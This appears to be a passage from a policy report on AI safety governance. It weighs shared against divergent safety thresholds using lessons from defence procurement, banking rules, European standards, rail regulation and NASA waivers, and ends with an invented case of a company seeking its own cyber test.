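In his later thesis, Cameron surveyed 16 companies and studied three in detail. Commonality fell by 50% over ten years at a heavy equipment maker. He found that divergence reduced the savings on parts inventory, raised spending on quality and made manufacturing harder to coordinate, but didn't always lead to a poor return on the platform as a whole. He also found that the first products, which paid for the platform, earned weaker returns and recovered little from later products.

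The first company to develop a shared AI test could face the same problem. It would pay for the work and its rivals could use the result, so each company has a reason to wait or to build a cheaper test for itself. But a safety framework is easier to change back than a vehicle because the company has no factory equipment to replace. Two companies could adopt the same threshold next month if they agreed on it, though they would still have to retest their models before outsiders could compare the models.

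### The case for variation

A common standard also disadvantages every party that would be better served by something else. It would have left the Navy with a fighter it couldn't fly from its carriers and the EU with an AI standard that fell short of its own law.

Variation is also useful when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose each new way of testing for a dangerous capability has a 30% chance of working well. If four companies all choose the same method, their chance of success is 30%. If they each try a different one, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The companies benefit only if they can tell which method worked and then adopt it, and real companies' safety frameworks suggest they are slow to copy each other.

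Variety can also help with unexpected dangers. RAND points out that the United States had several types of jet fighter in 1950, when the Soviet-designed MiG-15 outperformed them all in Korea. The Air Force quickly upgraded one of them, the F-86, to nearly match the MiG-15. It might not have had that option if it had relied on a single joint fighter.

In the same study, RAND estimated the risk of relying on one design by counting the days on which the Air Force had stood down a whole fleet of one fighter type because of a safety or maintenance problem. On average, a type was out of action 2.2% of the time, or about eight days a year. With two types, the chance that both are out of action at once is 0.022², or about 0.05%, roughly four hours a year. RAND had no official record of these events and relied on published reports, so it thinks the true risk is higher.

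The calculation assumes that the two types fail independently. If they shared an engine, and engine faults accounted for 0.5 of the 2.2 percentage points, both fleets would be out of action at least 0.5% of the time, about ten times as often as if they failed independently. Having two types also makes smaller problems more common, since the chance that at least one type is out of action rises to 4.4%.

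This argument does not apply directly to AI companies' tests, because an air force can keep flying as long as one type works, but a single dangerous model that passes its test may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose ten companies each have a dangerous model, and each test has a 10% chance of a blind spot that hides the danger. If all ten use the same test, there is a 10% chance that all ten models pass. If each company uses its own test, and the blind spots are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous model passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

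Different tests protect the public only if evaluators run several of them on the same model. If all ten companies had to pass the same two independent tests, the chance of missing the danger would fall to 1%. Shared error is therefore a good reason to have more than one common test, but a poor reason for each company to have its own.

### Would one AI authority be slower or easier to capture?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compare a single global institution for AI with many separate ones. Speed is one of their arguments for separate institutions. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs, while in the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later talks also covered much more, so the number of parties may not explain the whole delay, but AI models change too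 quickly for a process that takes years.

A single institution may also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators kept legal obligations in the 2015 Paris climate agreement to a minimum so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The White House accord on AI has a similar weakness. Separate agreements would let willing companies accept stricter rules without waiting for the others.

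The argument about capture is less one-sided than critics of a companies' standards body suggest. With one regulator, lobbyists have one target, and if they succeed, the damage is widespread. But Cihon and colleagues point out that powerful organisations can send people to every meeting of many separate bodies, while small ones can't. Google can follow the drafting of European standards and three state laws at once, whereas a small charity would find it much easier to follow a single public process.

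Separate institutions can even undo each other's work. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to chemicals called HFCs. These are potent greenhouse gases, so the switch created a problem for climate policy, and countries needed a further amendment to resolve the conflict.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of a central body matters more than centralisation itself, and that a badly designed permanent body could be worse than fragmentation. They wrote about governments and global organisations, before AI companies had safety frameworks, but the warning also applies to a common threshold. If companies agree on a poor threshold and can't easily change it, they may all be equally unsafe. But separate rules can take decades to come together, as many trade agreements did before they merged into the World Trade Organization.

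### When is a variant worth its cost?

In the simple model of tailoring, a variant is worth its cost to the group if its maker's gain *g* is greater than the combined loss *nc*. The arguments for variation add a benefit *b* to everyone else, such as what they learn from an experiment. The model also needs a term *h* for harm to people outside the group, including the public. The variant is then justified if

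*g* + *b* > *nc* + *h*.

Only benefits that a country or company couldn't get by adding to the common text should count as justification for a variant. For example, a country that wants an extra test can usually require it alongside the common ones. Replacing the common tests would bring the country little more benefit and would prevent everyone from comparing results.

Nobody can put reliable numbers on these terms for AI safety rules, but a few questions are often enough to show which side is larger. The table applies those questions to two variants of these rules: the yearly independent audit in Illinois, and each company's own reading of words like "significant" in its threshold for help with biological weapons.

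| Question | Illinois audit | Own reading of "significant" |
|---|---|---|
| Does it meet a need that the common text doesn't? | Yes, California's law requires no independent audit | No, the weapon is equally dangerous whichever company's model helped |
| Does it leave the common text in place? | Yes, it adds a duty | There is hardly any common text to keep |
| Can outsiders still compare results? | Yes, the main definitions match | No |
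| Can others learn from it? | Yes, once the first audits are complete | Only if the company publishes the level it uses |
| Who bears the cost? | Mainly large developers | The public, if the reading is too lenient |

The Illinois audit passes this test, although nobody yet knows what it will cost or whether it will find anything. California and New York can see the results before deciding whether to copy it. That could change if other states wrote their own versions. One audit that several states accept would be a modest burden for a large developer, but ten audits with different rules would cost much more, and legislators would learn little more from them than from two or three.

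The companies' private interpretations of "significant" are not justified. Scientists don't know how much help is too much, so any common number would be a guess. That is a good reason not to set one yet, but it doesn't justify leaving outsiders to guess which level each company applies. Anthropic's trials come closer to a justified variant, because the company set a warning level in advance. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own levels and ran comparable trials, all three companies could learn from their differences.

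## Rules for keeping a common core

Nobody has yet kept a common AI safety threshold in force, so advice on doing so must come mostly from other fields. Each of the seven rules below either gives parties less reason to leave a shared standard or makes it easier to see when they have left. The table separates what has happened elsewhere from analogies and proposals.

| Rule | Observed elsewhere | Analogy or proposal for AI |
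|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the mandatory core small and put local needs in annexes | The F-35's cockpit stayed common while its airframes diverged | Which parts of a safety test belong in the core |
| 2. Agree how to measure before setting thresholds | European governments accepted each other's hardest smart-card tests because they shared methods | The same order for AI |
| 3. Let parties exceed the floor, but have them report in the common form too | Many certificates above EAL 2 count as EAL 2 abroad | A common report from companies with stricter rules |
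| 4. Give one body the power to refuse deviations | The tanker fleet kept one configuration, but Congress couldn't hold the Navy to a shared fighter | A body with authority over AI companies |
| 5. Publish each deviation with its reason, cost and expiry date | National rail rules in the EU fell sharply under public review | Cost figures and expiry dates |
| 6. Give every party the same test case and compare answers | Thirty-two banks turned out to rate the same borrowers very differently | Whether comparison makes companies converge |
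| 7. Revise on a common schedule | Delay in the United States led others to postpone Basel rules | A schedule fast enough for AI |

### A small core with public annexes

Every requirement in the core gives some party another reason to want an exception. An annex lets that party meet a local need while everyone else keeps the common text.

CENELEC, one of Europe's standards bodies, has official procedures for national exceptions to a shared standard. A country with an exception must still adopt the standard. CENELEC's *A-deviations* covers conflicts between a European standard and a country's law, and its *Special National Conditions (SNC)* covers national characteristics that a country can't change even over a long period, such as its climate. Britain, for example, has its own clearances in a standard for electrical safety on railways, because meeting the common ones would mean altering many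 structures at very high cost.

CENELEC wants countries to raise such problems when drafting starts, so drafters can try to avoid an exception by rewording the common text. Its members also notify one another before they begin national work, which gives them a chance to do it jointly. But notification doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine a draft. CENELEC (2025) reports that nobody consulted it on a national draft under the relevant EU regulation, because its national committees had received no comments.

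For AI, the core could contain the test tasks, the computing budget, the scoring method and the items in an incident report. Annexes could cover local legal duties and dangers that only some parties test for. The main risk is that the core becomes too small to be useful. ISO's management standards share clause numbers, titles and core definitions (ISO, 2021), but companies that shared only the headings of a safety framework could still apply completely different thresholds. The core can also grow too large, as it did when the F-35's planners moved from shared components to a shared airframe.

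### Measure first, then set the level

Under the Basel rules, two banks can hold quite different amounts of capital against the same loans and still report the same capital ratio, because each uses its own risk model. A common AI threshold would have the same weakness if each company chose its own test.

The choice of measure can change which models cross a threshold. In results that Anterola and colleagues collected from the 32-step simulated attack, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both completed an average of 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished the whole attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. A threshold of 20 steps on average would treat the models alike, while a threshold of five full completions in ten attempts would separate them. An earlier report gave Mythos Preview only three completions in ten, which would have put it below the second threshold instead of above it.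 With so few attempts, the difference between the two Mythos Preview results could be chance.

If the parties agree on the measurement before the threshold, each company that knows its models' scores has a reason to argue for a threshold just above the highest one. The parties could reduce this problem by setting the threshold before they test their newest models. They also need a deadline for setting it, or a company that dislikes thresholds could keep the discussion on methods indefinitely.

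Rule 3 lets a company be stricter than the shared minimum while keeping its results comparable with those of other companies. Anthropic, for example, could keep its expert trials in biology and still publish the result of a shared test. The company would pay for two tests, and readers might think its model less safe than that of a rival that had searched less thoroughly. Listing the shared result separately from any additional findings would make that mistake less likely.

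Rule 6 would adapt the 32-bank exercise to AI. Each party would run its own test on the same reference models, and the others would compare the verdicts. There is no evidence that the exercise made the banks' estimates more alike, and comparing verdicts can't reveal a danger that every test misses. Even the 32-step attack has not been independently replicated, according to Anterola and colleagues.

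### Who should be able to refuse

The American space shuttle programme shows what can happen when the people who want an exception also grant it. The managers responsible for cost and schedule also controlled engineering and safety. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia, said in a news report by Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." According to the board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's list of critical items in 2003 contained 4,222 whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them (77%). Many of these waivers may have been unavoidable, because NASA granted them when it couldn't redesign or replace a part.

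The Columbia Accident Investigation Board contrasted NASA with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. A SUBSAFE manager who wants to change a safety requirement needs approval from both the organisation that sets the requirements and the one that checks compliance, and the Navy grants few waivers. The Board recommended a similar independent authority for NASA, with control over technical requirements and all waivers. It also reported a failure rate of 2.9% for rockets that an independent organisation had checked for the Air Force, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets. The two groups of rockets may have differed in other ways, so the checks may not explain the whole gap.

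CENELEC's procedure is partial evidence against this rule, because CENELEC has kept common standards with a much weaker power to refuse deviations. A country's right to ask for a deviation "cannot be denied". The drafting committee may only check whether the standard conflicts with the country's law, using fully documented, convincing and verifiable evidence. It can't challenge the law itself, and a country that disagrees can appeal to CENELEC's Technical Board. This probably works because EU law already limits how far most members' laws can conflict with European standards. AI companies have no comparable limit on their safety frameworks.

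EU law gives rail regulators a stronger position. Governments must notify their national rail rules to the EU Agency for Railways (ERA), which examines them and publishes the rules it accepts and those it rejects. The European Commission's *Progress made towards achieving interoperability of the Union rail system* (2025) reports that the number of national rules fell 94%, from 13,459 in January 2016 to 796 in June 2024. This is the best evidence that a review body can reduce variation. However, the early figures include Britain, which the Commission stopped counting after 2019, and the common rules also expanded to replace national ones. The Commission still describes the clean-up as "in its infancy".

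A technical board independent of the companies would be the best body to hold the power to refuse requests for variants. If companies judged each other's requests, they could trade favours, and a single government with that power might protect its own industry. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could host such a board, but only if its founders couldn't overrule it whenever a decision hurt them.

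Voting rules matter most in appeals against the board's decisions. Suppose three companies and two governments each have one vote. The companies can always approve one another's deviations by three votes to two. If the company requesting a deviation can't vote, two company votes and two government votes remain. The governments can then block the deviation together, provided a tie upholds the board's rejection. But excluding the applicant also lets the other two companies block a rival's reasonable request for commercial reasons, so the board should publish its technical findings before the vote.

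The board also needs money that doesn't depend on its decisions. In 1990 Congress's auditors warned that NASA's safety offices got most of their funds from the programmes they were supposed to oversee, and NASA still hadn't centralised the funding in 2003. If one AI company paid $6 million of a testing board's $10 million budget, it could influence the board by threatening to stop paying, even if it had no vote. Members could pay several years in advance to prevent this. The tanker fleet already gives all its members equal rights, so their votes don't depend on their payments.

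### A register that doesn't fill up

When CENELEC approves a deviation, it prints the details in an annex to the standard and mentions the deviation in the foreword. KAN (2015) explains that the annex appears in every national version, although the deviation applies only in the country concerned, so a French reader can see what Germany has changed. CENELEC's Technical Board also monitors how many deviations each country has.

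The rail registers are public too. ERA's *Evaluation Report* (2022) examines each country's rules and lists the number its government reported and the results. According to ERA's *National Rules*, governments must report new rules and should delete obsolete ones, and the agency is building a single database to replace the current registers.

The shuttle's waivers show why a register also needs expiry dates. More than 36% of the waivers for the most critical items had gone without review for ten years. After the Columbia accident, NASA spent two years reviewing every waiver and cut the total from nearly 6,000 to about 500, according to Kelly's *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (2005). Thousands had covered parts that no longer flew, redesigned systems or outdated procedures. NASA had also cleared out its waivers after the Challenger accident in 1986, and most of those on the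 books in 2003 had been there since then. The second review gave managers a clearer list of dangers, but much of the reduction came from clearing outdated paperwork, so it doesn't measure how much safer the shuttle became.

CENELEC checks whether deviations are still valid every five years, when it reviews the standard. That is far too slow for AI tests, and a 12-month limit would be better. CENELEC also doesn't ask for a cost estimate. CEN's *A-deviations checklist for action* requires the exact legal requirement, the reasons for it and the clauses it affects. Adding an estimate of the cost to other parties would help in deciding whether an exception is worthwhile, although companies will tend to underestimate that cost.

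AI companies still need to get much better even at explaining why they depart from a standard. Stelling and colleagues scored one company 0% on justifying and documenting its departures from the risk limits used in other industries. A register would make such gaps obvious, but it could fail if members renewed every entry automatically or recorded so many trivial changes that nobody read it. For tests involving weapons, the board should see the full reason for a departure, and the public should get a version without dangerous details.

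### A timetable for everyone

A deviation can appear without a request if one party updates its test and the others don't. The EU revised its common rail specifications in 2019 and revised eight of the 11 again in 2023. It also stopped allowing railways to meet only part of the signalling specification and introduced specific transitional arrangements instead. National rules still apply to subjects that remain open, so a common timetable doesn't remove every variant.

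AI companies would need much more frequent revisions, perhaps every six months, with a faster procedure if someone leaks a test. A shared timetable can fail, as the Basel rules show, when one large member's delay gives the others a reason to wait. To avoid this, a revision should take effect on the agreed date unless a majority votes to postpone it. A party that needs more time could ask for a temporary deviation, which would appear in the register.

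### What holds a powerful member

A company or country that can leave may ignore a refusal, so the board's power depends on what the member would lose.

Market access is the strongest constraint on national variants. According to the Institute for Standardization of Moldova's *Adoption of European standards as Moldovan standards* (2026), the European Commission's view, following a 1980 court ruling, is that companies needn't comply with a country's deviation from a standard that falls under an EU directive. If a product meets the common standard, a country can restrict it only through the directive's safeguard procedure. In the simple model of tailoring, this reduces the gain *g* from a national variant, because the country can't use the variant to keep out foreign products.

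Copying that rule for AI safety would be risky because it could prevent governments from requiring tests beyond the common one. AI regulators could instead agree to accept the common test's results while keeping the right to require more tests. They could also block a company from selling a model if it had replaced the common test with its own without approval. Most governments would need a new law to block such sales.

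Governments can change their purchasing conditions more easily. The United States already sets such conditions for security products, and it could buy AI services only from companies that run the common test. A company that sells mainly to consumers would have little reason to run the test to meet this condition.

Recognition of results matters most to small companies. If leaving the agreement meant paying for one more $300,000 test, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend only 0.0015% of that revenue on it. Publicity costs a company even less unless customers or recruits act on it. Governments can also disregard bad publicity. The EU kept its discount for loans to small businesses for a decade after the Basel reviewers gave it a failing grade.

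None of these measures can reliably keep a government with a large market of its own in the common core. The other members could restrict its companies' sales or refuse to recognise its tests, but they would also lose access to useful products. They may do better to maintain the core and make it easy for the government to return.

### A company asks for its own test

In this invented case, five members share a cyber threshold: the companies Alder, Birch and Cedar, and the governments of Northland and Southland. A model needs stronger safeguards if it completes a simulated attack in at least 4 of 20 attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt. An independent board decides on deviations, and the five members hear appeals under the voting rule described above.

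In March 2027 Cedar asks to replace the shared test with its own for every release. It names the clauses it wants to change and encloses its test. The shared test costs $300,000 and takes three weeks, while Cedar's costs $40,000 and takes two days. Cedar would keep the threshold of 4 in 20.

CENELEC would reject this request at once, because Cedar has neither a conflicting law nor an unchangeable local condition. The AI board is more open to experiments because nobody yet knows which tests work best. The board already has shared-test results for five reference models, so it only needs to run Cedar's test on them.

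| Reference model | Shared test, successes in 20 | Cedar's test, successes in 20 | Do the verdicts agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes, below |
| Model 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes, below |
| Model 3 | 5 | 2 | No, only the shared test finds the danger |
| Model 4 | 9 | 3 | No, only the shared test finds the danger |
| Model 5 | 14 | 8 | Yes, above |

Cedar's test ranks the models in the same order as the shared test but is harder to complete, so its threshold of 4 successes is too lenient. Lowering the threshold to 2 would reproduce all five of the shared test's verdicts, but not reliably. If Model 3's true success rate on Cedar's test is 10%, it has only a 61% chance of succeeding at least twice in 20 attempts. If its true rate on the shared test is 25%, it has a 77% chance of succeeding at least four times in 20 attempts.

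In May the board refuses the full replacement but lets Cedar use its quick test for minor updates. New models must always take the shared test. If an update succeeds even once on the quick test, Cedar must run the shared test before releasing it. An update like Model 3 would still have no successes on the quick test 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

Cedar appeals. Alder and Birch vote for the full replacement because they hope to get the same freedom later, and both governments vote against it. The vote is tied two to two, so the board's decision stands. If Cedar could have voted, it would have won by three votes to two.

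The register entry reads as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Party | Cedar |
| Common rule | Shared cyber test before every release |
| Deviation | Quick test for minor updates, then the shared test after any success |
| Reason | The shared test takes three weeks |
| Evidence | Results of both tests on five reference models |
| Cost | $200,000 to run Cedar's test on the five reference models, paid by Cedar, and a 12% chance of missing an update like Model 3 |
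| Condition | The board retests two updates that the quick test cleared |
| Vote on appeal | Alder and Birch for Cedar, Northland and Southland against |
| Expiry | 31 May 2028 |

The board reviews the deviation in April 2028, after Cedar has released ten minor updates. Four succeeded at least once on the quick test and went on to the shared test, where one reached the threshold and received stronger safeguards. Cedar spent $1.6 million on testing (10 × $40,000 + 4 × $300,000). Running the shared test on all ten would have cost $3 million.

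The board has also retested two of the other six updates, and one completed the shared attack in 5 of 20 attempts. Cedar had been selling that update without stronger safeguards for four months. The register listed the chance of such a miss but not the harm it might cause, so the $1.4 million saving now looks less attractive.

Using 40 attempts instead of 20 would reduce the chance of missing an update like Model 3 to about 1.5%, and the quick test would cost at most $80,000. Alder has meanwhile asked for the same deviation. CENELEC advises drafters to try to change the common text when several countries make similar requests, and the five members follow that advice. At the scheduled revision in May, they change the common procedure to include a 40-attempt quick test for minor updates, and Cedar's deviation expires at the end of the month. The board takes over the test and replaces its tasks,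 because Cedar's developers have known the old ones for more than a year.
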